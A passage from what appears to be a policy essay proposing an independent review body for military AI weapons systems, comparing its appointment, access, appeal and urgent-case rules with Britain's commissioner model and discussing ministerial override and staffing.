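|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Prime Minister appoints commissioners for three years, on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges | The same for judges; a similar outside panel recommends engineers |
| Removal | Normally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament | The same |
| Access | Officials must provide the information and documents the commissioners need | The same duty for the department and its suppliers, including raw test data |
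| Decision | The minister and a commissioner must both approve | The department's lawyers and the outside body must both approve |
| Appeal | The minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider a refusal | The department can appeal a refusal, and an internal reviewer can appeal an approval |
| Urgent cases | The minister can act first; a commissioner decides within three working days | Troops can use the system first; the body decides within a fixed number of days |

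Under the appointment and removal rules, the defence minister could neither choose these reviewers nor move them to another post, a protection that most weapons reviewers lack. The access rule would also let a company like Anthropic take its evidence of unreliability to the body rather than to the newspapers. The body could test that evidence, which might turn out to be wrong or self-serving.

Part of the British model would work badly for weapons review. A commissioner applies the same principles as a court reviewing an official decision, and so will usually uphold a minister's decision if it is reasonable. A weapons body that worked this way would mostly check the department's reasoning against the department's own evidence. The body would instead need to order tests and reach its own view of the results. It would also have to leave small software updates to the department, because reviewing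 them would take up all its time.

The government could keep the power to overrule the review body if it had to do so openly. A minister who wanted to override a refusal would sign the decision, give reasons and send both, with the body's opinion, to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. This would address the objection that unelected judges and engineers shouldn't be able to deny the armed forces a weapon. The elected government would still decide, as the Pentagon's supporters say they want, and elected members outside the government would know what it had decided.

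Staffing the body would be harder than arranging appeals. Britain has plenty of retired judges to hear appeals but, like Sweden, would probably find that many of the qualified engineers already work for the ministry or its suppliers. The body would have to pay them well enough to leave those jobs, and probably keep them from going straight back afterwards.
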